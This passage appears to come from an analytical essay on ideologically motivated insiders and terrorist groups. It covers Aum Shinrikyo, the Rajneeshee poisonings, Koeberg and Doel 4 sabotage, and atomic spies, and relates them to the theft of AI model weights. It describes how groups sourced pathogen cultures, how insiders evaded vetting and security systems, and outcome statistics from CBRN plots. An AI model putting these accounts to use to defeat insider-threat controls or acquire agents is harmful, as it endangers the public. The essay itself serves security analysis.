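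Ouchi later testified that Asahara always used several people for a crime. They watched one another, and each assumed somebody else would speak up if something was really wrong. Asahara used the presence of others to make sure nobody stopped, whereas security planners often require two people for a sensitive task so that one can stop the other.

Asahara gave the religious justification afterwards, in a sermon in April 1989. He taught that an enlightened person may kill somebody who is accumulating bad karma, because death spares the victim a worse rebirth. That autumn Tsutsumi Sakamoto, a lawyer for members' families, threatened to expose Aum. He had found out, among other things, that the story about Kyoto University and the blood was false. In the early hours of 4 November, Aum members killed him, his wife and their one-year-old son at home.

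Nakagawa was in the group that went to the house. He had been a full-time member for about two months, and Danzig and colleagues think the others included him because he was a doctor. Afterwards he became nervous and depressed. Asahara had him shut for a month in a cell just big enough to lie down in, where a screen played sermons day and night. Nakagawa told the interviewers that by the end he felt stable and trusted Asahara. He said that unfortunately none of the later violence had troubled him.

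In February 1990 Asahara and 24 others stood for the Japanese parliament. They spent about $7 million and all lost. Asahara won 1,783 of roughly 500,000 votes in his district, fewer than Aum had members. Bleek considers the defeat the apparent trigger for Aum's shift from trying to survive the apocalypse to trying to start it. Soon after the defeat, Asahara first ordered his followers to obtain a biological weapon.

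The election defeat can't have been the whole cause, because Aum had already murdered four people. Danzig and colleagues report that Asahara had decided in 1989 to hasten the end and had told Joyu to prepare for Aum to change from a religious organisation to a military one. The election then seemed to offer a way to take power without an attack. Asahara reasoned in advance that losing would be a sign from God to go ahead with the destruction, so he would probably have found some justification for it sooner or later.

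Tsuchiya's work changed in smaller steps. By his own account, Murai told him in 1993 that enemies might attack Aum with chemical weapons and asked him to find out how to identify the substances. Murai next wanted a small sample of nerve gas for testing, and then tonnes of it, which Tsuchiya said he was reluctant to make. Tsuchiya was under sentence of death and had reasons to remember events this way, though Danzig and colleagues found that their interviewees often admitted blame frankly. If his account is roughly right, the request for defensive research led him to begin work he might have refused if Murai had asked for tonnes of nerve gas at the start.

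### What most members didn't know

Bleek estimates that roughly a dozen members of the inner circle personally carried out the crimes. He helped with the early stages of the research by Danzig and colleagues, so his estimate does not independently confirm their account. But the Senate investigators also distinguished an inner circle who knew what Aum was from tens of thousands of innocent devotees. Ordinary members who worked in the weapons buildings often did not know what the buildings were for, or believed the work was for defence.

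Each crime made it harder for the inner circle to leave, because anyone who went to the police would be confessing to murder. Asahara made sure they understood this. A few days after the Sakamoto killings, he gathered the men who had done it. Nobody mentioned Sakamoto, but an aide read out the criminal law, under which they faced the death penalty. Danzig and colleagues also think the secrets and the danger gave the leaders a sense of shared achievement.

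Kazuaki Okazaki's case shows both the strength and the limits of this hold. He had taken part in killing Taguchi and the Sakamoto family, but guilt did not keep him in Aum, and during the election campaign he ran off with $1.5 million. He still didn't turn the others in, and he bargained with Asahara for part of the money in return for silence.

On 20 March 1995, Aum members released sarin on five Tokyo subway trains, killing 13 people. The five who carried it included a physician, Ikuo Hayashi, and a physicist, Kenichi Hirose. Members kept silent until the police moved in, and Hayashi was among the senior figures who began to confess that spring. The World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Aum Shinrikyō Timeline* records that between 80 and 90 percent of members then left. Some probably left because they feared the police or their neighbours, but one would expect so many to leave if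 the confessions were news to most of them. The Cult Education Institute's *25 years after Tokyo subway attack* gives an official estimate of about 1,650 members in the successor groups in 2019.

Secrecy deprived Aum of a good deal of expertise. Asahara could not advertise for a bacteriologist as a company could. He had to pick from the people he trusted, so he put Endo, who had trained on viruses, in charge of a programme that used bacteria. Joyu once tried to hire a Russian engineer with experience of making sarin, but failed. Danzig and colleagues therefore worry about a group that happens to contain many biologists, as they think an ecoterrorist group might, because it would not have to choose between skill and loyalty.

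Stealing model weights would change that trade-off, because a mediocre engineer with the right permissions would be more useful to a group than a brilliant one without them.

### A sympathiser in a laboratory

Aum did once need something that a laboratory controlled. In 1992 Endo wanted a culture of the anthrax bacterium, but he didn't want to order one because the purchase would leave a record. Nakagawa told Danzig and colleagues that Endo tried to steal it from a research institute, failed, and then turned to a supporter outside Aum who could give him access. None of their interviewees knew who the supporter was.

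Danzig and colleagues think the anthrax probably came from a friend of Endo's from his time at Obihiro University of Agriculture and Veterinary Medicine, which had a large anthrax collection. They asked a geneticist to re-examine a sample from one of Aum's attacks, and its genome closely matched a vaccine strain that the university had held. However, vets all over the world use closely related vaccine strains, so the sample could have come from somewhere else. Endo refused to be interviewed. Danzig and colleagues stress that the evidence is not conclusive, and Bleek calls the theory plausible but speculative.

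Souichi Makino, a professor who worked on anthrax at Obihiro, guessed instead that Aum members might have enrolled at the university to learn something useful and taken the vaccine strain without permission. In that case, Aum would have placed its own people inside the university rather than relied on a sympathiser.

Even if the theory that Danzig and colleagues prefer is right, nobody knows what the friend believed. An old classmate asking for a vaccine strain, which is harmless to people, could have seemed like a researcher in a hurry. Someone who hands something over as a favour need not share the requester's ideology, and may never learn what the favour was for.

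### Members in the army, the police and industry

Aum's other contacts inside institutions are better documented. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reported that Aum had obtained lists of hundreds of members of Japan's Self-Defense Forces and tried to recruit them, giving priority to an elite airborne brigade. Aum also tapped the brigade commander's telephone. Former followers said about 100 soldiers joined, including 60 who had already left the forces. The forces admitted to 20, counting both serving and former members. The former followers also remembered at least two serving police officers, a sergeant and an assistant inspector.

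The lists and the telephone tap are good evidence that Aum tried to recruit soldiers, but these numbers don't show that it did so very well. Aum had about 10,000 members in a country of 125 million, or one person in 12,500. The Self-Defense Forces had roughly 240,000 personnel, so if soldiers had joined at the same rate as everyone else, about 19 of them would have been members. The official figure is no higher than that. The former followers' figure works out to about 40 serving soldiers, twice as many as expected by chance, but soldiers and Aum members were both mostly young, which could account for some of the difference.

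A few recruits were enough to do damage. According to the Senate investigators, soldiers from the airborne brigade helped Aum break into a police office and a Mitsubishi Heavy Industries plant in Hiroshima, gave other members military training, and warned the leaders that the police were planning a raid. Aum carried out the subway attack in response to that warning.

In May 1995 police arrested a serving sergeant, Tatsuya Toyama, and a senior Mitsubishi researcher, Hideo Nakamoto, over the Hiroshima break-in. The Los Angeles Times (1995) reported that police accused both of trespassing at the research centre where Nakamoto worked. Mitsubishi said it kept no military secrets there. After another burglary, at the electronics company NEC, police found floor plans of six major electronics firms and the names of dozens of Aum members who worked for electronics and chemical companies. Police suspected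 sympathisers had supplied the plans.

In all these cases, Aum seems to have found people who already had the jobs it needed. There is little sign that it told members to apply for them. A group with thousands of members may not need to, because it can search its membership list for people who already work somewhere useful, while a group as small as R.I.S.E. has no such list.

The closest case to placement involved contractors and came to light in 2000. Aum followers whom police had not implicated in the subway attack had gone into the software business. The Cult Education Institute's *From Sarin to Software* describes about 40 designers, all Aum members, who worked for little or no pay, which let their firms undercut competitors by up to a third. The firms took work from subcontractors several layers below the final customer, who often did not know who was writing the code.

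Aum-linked software firms had at least 10 government agencies and more than 80 large companies as customers, according to a *New York Times* report in CESNUR's *Aum Shinri-kyo and Related Controversies*, a collection of press coverage by a centre that studies new religions. A Japanese newspaper that CESNUR also reproduces put the total at 190. The police were a customer, and The Irish Times' *Cult had access to police secrets* reported that Aum gained access to classified information through the work. The army delayed starting up a new communications system, according to The Japan Times' *Agencies examine software supplied by Aum-linked firms* (2000).

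Aum's software work may have been only a way of making money. The Cult Education Institute's *Aum developed MSDF software* reports that Joyu denied Aum had meant to obtain confidential data, though he would have denied it in any case. Defence officials said that a naval system an Aum affiliate had worked on had shown no technical problems. The firms' low prices are enough to explain how they won the contracts, and nobody has pointed to an attack that used the access. Still, five years after the group committed mass murder with nerve gas, its members were working on police and military computers, possibly without any plan to infiltrate them.

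### The Rajneeshees and their own laboratory

Followers of the Indian guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh built a commune of several thousand people in rural Oregon in the early 1980s and quarrelled with their neighbours over land use. In September and October 1984, some of them put salmonella into salad bars and other food at ten restaurants in The Dalles, the county's main town. They did not need to recruit an insider from outside the group. According to *A Large Community Outbreak of Salmonellosis Caused by Intentional Contamination of Restaurant Salad Bars* (Török and colleagues, 1997), 751 people fell ill, none of whom died.

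The commune's leaders wanted to win control of the county government, which could block their building plans. They hoped to make enough residents too sick to vote in the November election, and the restaurant poisonings were a trial run. The leaders had also brought in large numbers of homeless people from American cities to register as voters. When the county blocked these registrations, the leaders gave up on the election and didn't repeat the poisoning.

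The commune members who wanted the bacteria were in the same small circle as those entitled to order them. The commune's medical corporation had a licensed clinical laboratory. Such laboratories keep bacterial samples to check their tests, so the commune could lawfully buy them from a medical supplier. A nurse, Ma Anand Puja, ran the medical services and was close to Ma Anand Sheela, the guru's secretary, who effectively governed the commune.

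Aum later had its own hospital, and Danzig and colleagues suggest that it could have obtained cultures under cover of research. But Aum's leaders were too worried about leaving a paper trail to order anthrax. The Rajneeshees did order their cultures, and the paper trail eventually helped convict them, but only after someone had a reason to look for it.

For a year almost nobody suspected the Rajneeshees of causing the salmonella outbreak. Public health officials at first blamed poor hygiene among restaurant workers. When a local congressman, James Weaver, accused the group in a House speech in February 1985, many people thought he was being unfair to an unpopular religion. In September 1985 Sheela and several allies fled to Europe, and Rajneesh told reporters that they had poisoned people. Police searched the commune and found the outbreak strain of salmonella in its laboratory. Sheela and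 Puja later pleaded guilty.

In both groups, the inner circle kept its secret until its members quarreled or the police arrested them. Colleagues and customers outside the circle noticed very little.

### A person who turns alone

People who radicalise alone in a trusted job don't appear in the history of groups, so that history is a poor source of evidence about them. None of the Aum members described above radicalised this way. Nakamoto, the Mitsubishi researcher, comes closest because he already held a senior post, but the break-in was an Aum operation and a serving soldier took part.

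Making a weapon alone is hard, and even Aum needed dozens of people and several years to make one that worked. But working alone removes the main risks that groups run. Taguchi knew what had happened to Majima because he had been there. Schwandner and Pera had to approach strangers, one of whom seems to have gone to the authorities. An employee who acts alone out of conviction and already has access doesn't need to recruit anyone who might object.

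## Trusted staff who acted on their beliefs

Rodney Wilkinson had a useful job and went looking for a movement that could use it, whereas Aum Shinrikyo searched its membership for people with such jobs. Wilkinson was a white South African and former national fencing champion who hated apartheid. In December 1982 he planted four bombs at the Koeberg nuclear power station near Cape Town.

### Koeberg

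Nobody checked Wilkinson's background when he started as a draftsman for a contractor at Koeberg in 1978. As a conscript in Angola, he and a dozen other soldiers had deserted in an army truck loaded with beer, which he crashed. Van Wyk (2015) argues in *Nuclear terrorism in Africa* that a check would have revealed both the desertion and his anti-nuclear views.

Wilkinson has given conflicting accounts of why he took the job at Koeberg. *How we blew up Koeberg (… and escaped on a bicycle)* (Beresford, 1995) reports that he took it reluctantly after his commune ran out of money. He later told Davis (2020), in *The man who blew up Koeberg*, that he joined to find a way to sabotage the plant. The earlier account is probably nearer the truth, because it is less heroic and he gave it closer to the events. In both accounts he disliked the project before he joined, but they differ on when he decided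 to act.

After 18 months Wilkinson stole a set of building plans, encouraged by his girlfriend, Heather Gray, and the couple took them to the African National Congress (ANC) in Zimbabwe. The ANC, a banned guerrilla movement that feared government spies, vetted Wilkinson more carefully than the nuclear power station had, and had Soviet and Western scientists check the plans.

Wilkinson expected the ANC to send a saboteur, but Mac Maharaj, a senior ANC official, suggested that he sabotage the plant himself, because he could reach parts of it that a trained guerrilla could not. To his surprise, Koeberg rehired him, this time to map pipes and valves, which took him into its most sensitive areas. Whatever he had intended in 1978, he now meant to attack the plant, and again nobody checked him. He said in an interview for the Center for Public Integrity's *South African who attacked a nuclear plant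 is a hero* that he sometimes denounced the government and its nuclear programme over drinks at the site's bar. His drinking companions didn't report him, and his colleagues gave him a farewell party on the day he left.

The explosions did about 500 million rand of damage and delayed the plant by 18 months. They hurt nobody, because the ANC had insisted on acting before the reactors contained fuel and when the target areas would be empty. Investigators suspected a team of highly trained saboteurs and never identified Wilkinson. A newspaper named him in 1995, and the Truth and Reconciliation Commission (1999) granted him amnesty. According to the Mail & Guardian, a Koeberg executive later claimed that the plant had foreseen the attack and even its likely date, 16 December. The attack came one day after that date. If the claim is true, the managers expected an attack but did not know that the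 attacker worked for them.

Many South Africans regard Wilkinson as a hero, so a security manager cannot plan only for insiders with repugnant beliefs. His first offence was taking documents, and he might well have stopped there without the ANC's request, training and explosives.

### Doel 4 and the worker who went to Syria

On 5 August 2014 someone deliberately drained the lubricating oil from the steam turbine of Doel 4, a Belgian reactor near Antwerp. The turbine seized up and the reactor shut down automatically. The turbine is in the non-nuclear part of the plant, so there was no danger of a radiation leak. The reactor restarted on 19 December, according to *Doel 4*, a statement by its operator, Electrabel. BRF, Belgium's German-language broadcaster, puts the cost of repairs and lost production at nearly €140 million.

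Galindo reported in *Police call for witnesses to identify man suspected of sabotaging nuclear reactor* that prosecutors had concluded the culprit was an employee or subcontractor with access to the area. The plant had too few cameras, and its badges did not limit workers to the areas they needed, so there were many possible suspects. The investigation lasted seven years and ended without charges, according to The Brussels Times' *Enquiry into nuclear plant sabotage comes to no conclusion*. There had been other suspicious acts at the plant, such as shutting down pumps and putting glue in locks, and BRF reported two sabotage attempts in the weeks before the turbine failed.

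Doel 4 is a clear case of sabotage by an insider, but it is not evidence about ideology. Investigators considered both terrorism and an employee's grudge. Nobody claimed responsibility, which counts slightly against a political motive, since people who want to make a statement usually want others to hear it. The ANC, for example, claimed responsibility for the Koeberg attack within a day or so.

Discussions of the sabotage at Doel 4 often mention Ilyass Boughalab, who had inspected welds there for a contractor. He had left nearly two years before the sabotage, so he was not responsible for it. *Confronting the Risk of Nuclear Terrorism in Belgium and Beyond* (Decker, 2016) reports that Belgium's security services completed his background check in 2009. He worked in the most secure parts of the plant until November 2012, when he went to Syria to fight for a jihadist group. A Belgian court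 convicted him in his absence, and he died in Syria in 2014. During the trial, The Brussels Times reported in *Sharia4Belgium one of the accused worked on the Doel nuclear site* that his former employer was very pleased with his work.

Boughalab's family said he became radical after he received his clearance. If they are right, there was nothing for the 2009 check to find. A spokeswoman for the nuclear regulator said much the same in NDTV's *Brussels attacks stoke fears about security of Belgian nuclear facilities*, adding that "you have to keep an eye on them at all points". Although he had adopted a violent ideology and had spent three years around a reactor, he went abroad to fight with a gun, and there is no sign that he misused his access.

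Alex Polfliet, an energy expert who wrote a book about the sabotage, points out that the plant later dismissed workers on security grounds, reportedly about 60, and that some of them had apparently been radicalised. BRF notes that this does not prove any of them drained the oil.

### Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall

Disclosing secrets is a closer parallel to the theft or release of model weights than sabotage is. Sabotage is hard to overlook, and engineers can usually repair the damage. Doel 4 was running again in less than five months. But a disclosed secret, like a copy of model weights, may escape notice for years, and nobody can take it back. Disclosure also takes less help than sabotage, since Wilkinson needed a handler and a supply of mines, while a person disclosing secrets needs only access and a recipient.

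Klaus Fuchs was a German physicist who joined the Communist Party in 1932 and fled to Britain the next year to escape the Nazis. In 1941 he began working on Britain's atomic bomb project, and from 1944 he worked in the theoretical division at Los Alamos, the American laboratory that designed the first bombs. He gave the Soviet Union detailed information about the plutonium bomb. After the war he ran the theoretical physics division at Harwell, Britain's atomic research centre, and continued to pass secrets.

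Fuchs was already a communist when he took the job, but he seems to have decided to spy only after he started. He said in his confession that he decided to inform the Soviet Union when he learned what the work was for. In 1934 the German consul in Bristol had told the local police that he was a communist. MI5, the British security service, knew of the report but gave it little weight because it came from Nazi officials. That was usually a reasonable way to treat such accusations, but it was a mistake in this case. Some MI5 officers raised doubts about him again in 1946, but their superiors decided that the risk was small.

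The British also had a practical reason to accept Fuchs. Many of their own physicists were busy with radar, and refugees had done some of the most important early work on the bomb. A rule that kept out everyone with a left-wing past would have stopped Fuchs, but it would also have deprived the Allies of a number of scientists who never betrayed anything. American codebreakers working on intercepted Soviet messages eventually found the evidence that led to him. He confessed in January 1950, and a British court sentenced him to 14 years in prison.

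Theodore Hall was 18 when he arrived at Los Alamos from Harvard in early 1944. That October, while Hall was on leave in New York, he and his former roommate Saville Sax approached Soviet representatives and offered them information about the bomb. No one had recruited him. He and Fuchs didn't know about each other, so the Soviet Union could check one man's reports against the other's.

Hall already held left-wing views when he was hired, and Sax was a communist sympathiser, but no well-known incident at Los Alamos should have given Hall away. The codebreakers eventually found his name in a Soviet message. FBI agents questioned him in 1951, but he admitted nothing. Prosecutors never charged him, partly because a trial could have revealed that the United States was reading Soviet messages. The public learned about him only in the mid-1990s.

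Hall's reasoning is the nearest precedent for a theft of weights on principle. He later said he had feared what the United States might do if it were the only country with atomic weapons. People who worry that a few companies will control AI have a similar fear of concentrated power, though nearly all of them pursue openness by lawful means. Hall gave the bomb's secrets only to Stalin's government, and in old age he admitted that he had been mistaken about the nature of the Soviet state. An engineer who gave weights to a rival country to prevent a monopoly could misjudge the recipient in the same way.

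The parallel is weaker in what the recipient could do with the information. Information about the bomb was useful only to a country that could build reactors and extract plutonium. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, and historians commonly estimate that spying saved it a year or two. Someone who receives model weights has the finished product and needs computers to run it.

### Chelsea Manning

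Fuchs and Hall, who gave secrets privately to one government, are precedents for the theft of weights. Chelsea Manning is a better precedent for their public release. In 2010 Manning, a US Army intelligence analyst, gave about 750,000 documents to WikiLeaks, which publishes leaked material. The documents included military reports from Iraq and Afghanistan and some 250,000 diplomatic cables. Manning was a junior soldier in her early twenties, but she could read them because the government had opened up its databases after the September 2001 attacks so that agencies could share information.

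Manning enlisted in 2007 and arrived in Iraq in late 2009. She told the court martial that the reports she read there had disturbed her and that she wanted to start a public debate about the wars and American foreign policy. Her objections, unlike Fuchs's communism, therefore seem to have grown stronger on the job. Prosecutors argued that she wanted notoriety. She was also isolated and in distress about her gender identity at a time when the army excluded transgender people, and it is hard to say how much this contributed to her decision.

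Before the deployment, some of Manning's supervisors doubted that she should go, but the unit was short of analysts. In Iraq she overturned a table during a counselling session, and a sergeant wrote memos about her mental state, yet she kept her access for months. Her supervisors saw an unhappy soldier, and nothing in her outbursts pointed to a plan to leak documents. The army found out about the leak because she told Adrian Lamo, a former hacker she had met online, and he reported her. A military judge sentenced her to 35 years in 2013, but President Obama shortened the sentence, and she left prison in 2017.

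WikiLeaks and several newspapers at first published the cables in batches, with some names removed to protect people who had talked to American diplomats. The complete, unedited collection came out in September 2011. An encrypted copy had been circulating online, and a book by two journalists had printed the password. Manning had no control over this. A person who gives weights to a small circle of trusted researchers would likewise depend on all of them being careful.

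Leaks on this scale are fairly new. A 2003 article on the psychology of spies left out leaking because it was not then a leading threat, according to a later essay by the same author, published by the CIA. The essay attributes the change mainly to the internet, mobile devices, social media and computing power. Fuchs had to understand the physics to pass it on, but Manning could not have read everything she copied, and an engineer would likewise not need to understand a model to steal its weights.

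### The anthrax letters

A few weeks after the attacks of September 2001, somebody posted letters containing anthrax spores to American journalists and politicians. At least 22 people caught anthrax and five died. The FBI eventually blamed Bruce Ivins, a senior anthrax researcher at the US Army's biodefence laboratory. He killed himself in July 2008, before prosecutors could charge him, so no court has tested the case.

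The letters contained the words "Death to America", but nobody thinks Ivins sympathised with al-Qaeda. Bunn and Sagan (2014), in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, think his main aim was to revive national interest in the danger of anthrax. He had helped to develop a controversial vaccine, earned fees from patents related to it, and wanted to impress a colleague. They also doubt that he meant to kill anyone, because he could have killed far more people if he had tried. On this account, he acted partly on a belief about what the country needed and partly for money, career and vanity, and it is difficult to know whether he would have acted on the belief alone.

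Bunn and Sagan are confident that Ivins did it, but a committee of the US National Academies concluded in 2011 that the science alone could not establish where the spores in the letters had come from. The FBI had other evidence, including Ivins's late hours in the laboratory, so the committee's finding doesn't clear him, but it leaves his case less settled than those of people who confessed.

Another panel, which had access to Ivins's psychiatric records, reported in 2011 that he had a long history of mental illness when the army laboratory hired him in 1980, and that this would have disqualified him from a clearance if officials had known about it. If the FBI is right, he had been a trusted employee for two decades when he mailed the anthrax letters.

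### What studies of American spies find

Researchers have counted motives only for spies who were caught, and they often have to infer those motives from court papers and newspaper reports. In this limited evidence, money was the most common motive during the Cold War. Taylor and Snow (1997), in *Cold War Spies*, found that it was the primary motive in 55.4 percent of cases. They also quote William Webster, a former head of the CIA, who told a reporter that he knew of no traitor since 1986 with any motive beyond money.

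PERSEREC, a US Defense Department research centre that keeps a database of Americans who spied, found that since 1990 money had declined as a primary motive and divided loyalties had become more common. The Washingtonian reports that divided loyalty was the only motive in 20 percent of cases before 1990 and 57 percent afterwards. History News Network's *A Spy's Motivation* reports that divided loyalty was the sole or main motive in fewer than one in five cases before 1990 and about half since.

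These numbers mostly reflect ties to foreign countries rather than a revival of ideology. The researchers defined divided loyalty as allegiance to "a foreign country or cause", and they attributed the increase largely to globalisation and immigration. Someone who spies for the country where their parents live may have no particular ideology. The period since 1990 also contains only a few dozen spies, so a handful of cases can change the percentage considerably. The share can also rise simply because fewer people are selling secrets.

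Ideological spying in the narrower sense was most common before 1947, when the statistics begin. Hundreds of Americans spied for the Soviet Union between the 1930s and 1945 because they thought communism offered humanity a better future, according to War on the Rocks' *The Big Breach*. Their numbers then fell, and ideological spies have been rare since the late 1970s. The statistics miss Hall's wartime spying, and they exclude Fuchs because he was not American. The history suggests that ideological spying comes in waves, when a cause attracts many educated people at once and some of them hold sensitive jobs. If so, a seventy-year average is a poor forecast for the AI industry, whose staff argue about whether their work might end the world.

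Motive figures also don't show when insiders decided to act. Britain's Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure examined this in its *Insider Data Collection Study* (2013), which covered about 120 British cases, including theft, leaks and spying. Only 6 percent of the insiders had joined intending to abuse their access. In 76 percent of cases, the insider had acted on their own initiative, without having infiltrated the organisation.

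Believers may be more likely than other insiders to plan ahead. Ana Montes, who opposed American policy in Central America, agreed to help Cuban intelligence before she joined the US Defense Intelligence Agency in 1985, and spied there for 16 years. Wilkinson had a plan when he returned to Koeberg. As far as anyone knows, Fuchs, Hall and Manning decided only after they were inside. Five cases are too few to calculate a rate, but they show that some believers plan before they get inside and others decide afterwards.

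### Why organisations miss insiders

Bunn and Sagan's guide draws on a 2011 workshop that compared nuclear plants with banks, casinos, drug manufacturers and intelligence agencies. Most of its ten lessons explain how competent organisations overlooked someone dangerous.

Organisations that regard their staff as an elite, such as intelligence agencies and nuclear laboratories, tell them how loyal they are because it is good for morale, and managers come to believe it. Casinos, by contrast, expect some employees to steal. In June 1984 Indira Gandhi, the Indian prime minister, sent troops against Sikh separatists in the Golden Temple at Amritsar. After death threats, her security staff strengthened the protection against outsiders. Officials suggested moving Sikh bodyguards to the outer perimeter, but she refused because she could not credibly call herself secular if she removed people for their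 religion. In October two of her Sikh bodyguards, including her personal favourite, killed her.

Gandhi's objection was serious because almost all the guards affected would have been loyal. But the case shows why Bunn and Sagan's second lesson is to distrust background checks. A check at hiring could not have predicted how the guards would feel about a later event. Checks also miss warning signs that already exist, and they don't help if criminals threaten an honest employee's family.

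The third lesson is that colleagues may see obvious warnings and do nothing. Nidal Hasan, an army psychiatrist who shot and killed 13 people at Fort Hood in Texas in 2009, had spent years defending suicide bombers in front of colleagues and superiors, yet every formal evaluation he received was positive. Removing him would have taken a great deal of paperwork, psychiatrists were scarce, and he was about to transfer to another base. Some officers also worried that disciplining a Muslim for his opinions would look like discrimination. Two offices of an FBI-led counterterrorism task force each thought the other was watching his emails.

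Sharif Mobley, who worked at five American nuclear plants between 2002 and 2008, called non-Muslim colleagues "infidels" and talked about holy war. Apparently none of his fellow union members reported it. He was later arrested in Yemen for alleged involvement with al-Qaeda. Like Boughalab, he isn't known to have harmed any plant where he worked.

Bunn and Sagan cite a study of computer sabotage in which 97 percent of the saboteurs had worried a supervisor or colleague beforehand. The study didn't count employees who worried their colleagues but did nothing wrong, and there were probably many more of them, so the figure doesn't show how likely a worrying employee is to commit sabotage.

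The same study found that 92 percent of the attacks followed a setback at work, such as a dismissal or a dispute. Bunn and Sagan reasonably conclude that employers should treat people well and listen to complaints. This would probably do less to prevent ideological cases, such as those of Wilkinson, Boughalab and Hall, who were not taking revenge on a boss. Wilkinson got on well enough with his colleagues to have a party, Boughalab's employer had no complaints, and Hall had been given a remarkable job at 18.

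Several of the other lessons concern misplaced faith in security systems. Managers rely too much on a single measure, such as a seal or a detector at the exit. They assume that staff follow the rules, although staff are often under pressure to finish a job. At Y-12, an American site that stores weapons-grade uranium, the security contractor cheated on its exercises for years by telling the guards in advance which buildings the mock attackers would target. The contractor earned $2.2 million in bonuses. Insiders may also know the system better than its designers do. Robert Hanssen, for example, who spied for Moscow, worked in FBI counterintelligence.

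Organisations also tend to plan for one insider at a time. In a survey of nuclear security experts from most of the countries that hold weapons-usable material, none rated a group of insiders as a highly credible threat. Yet about 10 percent of the crimes in one database of crimes at guarded facilities involved such a group. Organisations determined to prevent an incident may also neglect to plan for its aftermath, for fear of suggesting that one is possible. Bunn and Sagan admit that there is not much anyone can do after nuclear material is stolen beyond searching for it. Even a successful search would not help if model weights had been published.

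Bunn and Sagan chose these examples because they were instructive, and all of them are failures. Their guide does not include organisations that ignored the same warnings and came to no harm, so it shows how organisations miss insiders but cannot be used to estimate how often they do.

Bunn and Sagan's ninth lesson, which uses Ivins as its main example, applies most directly to a release of weights on principle. They warn that screening for loyalty and watching for links to terrorists or criminals will not catch a person who does something terrible "in pursuit of a distorted vision of the public good". An engineer who published weights so that everyone could share them might have no such links, and might feel more loyal than the managers to the company's founding ideals.

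## How often plots became attacks

Measuring how often extremists carry out their plans requires a list that includes the plans they didn't carry out. START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland, keeps the fullest public list for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. *Foundational Datasets* (Binder, 2025) reports that the list contains 593 events from 1990 to 2024 in which people with an ideological motive planned, sought or used such weapons. Of these, 284 (48 percent) were attacks or attempted attacks. In the others, the plotters gave up or the authorities stopped them first.

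That 48 percent is not a base rate (how often something happens in a defined population before one knows anything about the individual case), mainly because of how events get into the database. It therefore doesn't mean that a plot to use such a weapon has a roughly even chance of ending in an attack.

### What START counted

Few of these events resembled an attempt to end the world. Chemicals featured in 77 percent of the events and 84 percent of the attacks. Only 28 attacks involved a biological agent, and all of those since 2011 used a toxin (a poison that a living thing produces) rather than a germ that could spread from person to person. At least 122 of the 284 attacks took place during an insurgency, in countries such as Iraq, Afghanistan and Sri Lanka, and insurgents generally want to win a war and then govern.

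Binder attributes the surges of attacks in the busiest years to Aum Shinrikyo in the early 1990s, al-Qaeda in Iraq in 2007, and its successor, Islamic State, between 2014 and 2017. Events of all kinds have generally become rarer since about 2000. *Pick Your POICN* (Binder and Ackerman, 2019) introduced an earlier version of the database, which had 517 events from 1990 to 2017, or about 18 a year. No year since 2017 has had more than ten, and all the attacks since 2021 have been in Ukraine or Russia.

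Over the 35 years, these weapons are known to have killed 546 people, and at least 5,845 were injured. Binder knows of deaths in 65 of the 284 attacks, or 23 percent. (The report gives 31.3 percent, which doesn't match its own counts.) For 28 attacks, public information was too limited to establish the number of deaths, so the true death toll is probably higher.

The share of events that became attacks varies enormously with ideology:

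| Ideology | Events | Attacks or attempts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cult | 44 | 27 | 61% |
| Environmental | 2 | 2 | 100% |
| Animal rights | 11 | 8 | 73% |
| Anti-abortion | 22 | 22 | 100% |
| Islamist | 199 | 70 | 35% |
| Right-wing | 22 | 2 | 9% |
| All events, including other ideologies | 593 | 284 | 48% |

In Binder's last column, "success" means that an event reached an attack or an attempted attack, whether or not it hurt anybody. All the events involving anti-abortion activists count as successes. In the 1990s, some American anti-abortion activists poured butyric acid, which smells of vomit, into clinics. These were chemical attacks, but they have very little to do with mass killing.

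The 100 percent rate for environmentalists is based on only two events. If each had a 50 percent chance of ending in an attack, both would still do so a quarter of the time. The database also starts in 1990, so it leaves out R.I.S.E., the Chicago group whose plot the police ended in 1972. Adding that plot would lower the environmental rate to 67 percent.

START's companion database of individuals goes back to 1932 and lists 541 people, none of them classed as an environmentalist. It covers only people who have been identified, which could explain why it lists nobody for the two environmental attacks. But the founders of R.I.S.E. were arrested under their own names, and one had written a manifesto about saving the planet, so START either missed them or classed them under another heading.

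### Why the percentages are not odds

START's researchers work only from public sources such as news reports, and they don't interview investigators. Attacks usually make the news, but a plot that two people discuss for a month and then drop usually doesn't. Ackerman, Bale and colleagues (2014) built an earlier START database of perpetrators for *Anatomizing Chemical and Biological Non-State Adversaries*. They acknowledged that cases ending in the use of a chemical or biological agent were the most likely to be reported, and that numerous other plots might never come to light.

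Unrecorded plots could greatly change the rate for cults. START has 27 attacks and 17 plots that stopped short of one, a rate of 61 percent (27 of 44). If START knows of every attack but only a third of the plots that stopped short, the true number of those plots is 51 and the rate is about 35 percent (27 of 78). If it knows of only a tenth, the rate is 14 percent. Nobody knows the real fraction, and the people who could supply it have good reason to keep quiet.

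Errors can also push the rate the other way, because some recorded plots may have been much less serious than they seemed. The National Academies' *Chemical Terrorism* (2024) describes an American named Chamberlain, whom the authorities arrested over abrin, a plant poison, before he had developed a specific plan. Some suggested he was expecting the end times of the Book of Revelation, but his motive remains unclear. The judge later noted that prosecutors never had a reliable basis for claiming that the FBI found 1,000 to 2,000 lethal doses in his apartment. A researcher could reasonably classify the case as an apocalyptic plot, an ordinary crime, or hardly a plot at all.

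Governments can distort the count too. In 1998 the Chinese authorities reported 22 events by a single group, and they have reported only two others since 1990. At least 21 of the 22 must have been attacks, because START counts 23 attacks in China. About 7 percent of all the attacks in the database therefore come from one government's statements about one group. Breiger (2016), writing about the reliability of CBRN data, quotes the view that researchers have to look for a stable picture by comparing "always biased sources", but there may be few sources to compare for those 22 events.

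The cult row is also weak because it mostly describes Aum. START records 40 events and 27 attacks in Japan, and 44 events and 27 attacks by cults worldwide. If all the Japanese events were Aum's, all other cults together would account for four events in 35 years and possibly no attacks. The 61 percent would then describe how often one rich and determined group carried out its plans, and would be little evidence about the next apocalyptic group.

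Policing also affects the percentages. Police have searched hard for Islamist plots since 2001, and every plot they find early adds to the total and lowers the share that became attacks. An activist who considers releasing butyric acid at a clinic but stays home never appears in the data. The lower rates for Islamist events (35 percent) and right-wing events (9 percent) therefore don't mean that these plotters were less serious than the activists who used butyric acid.

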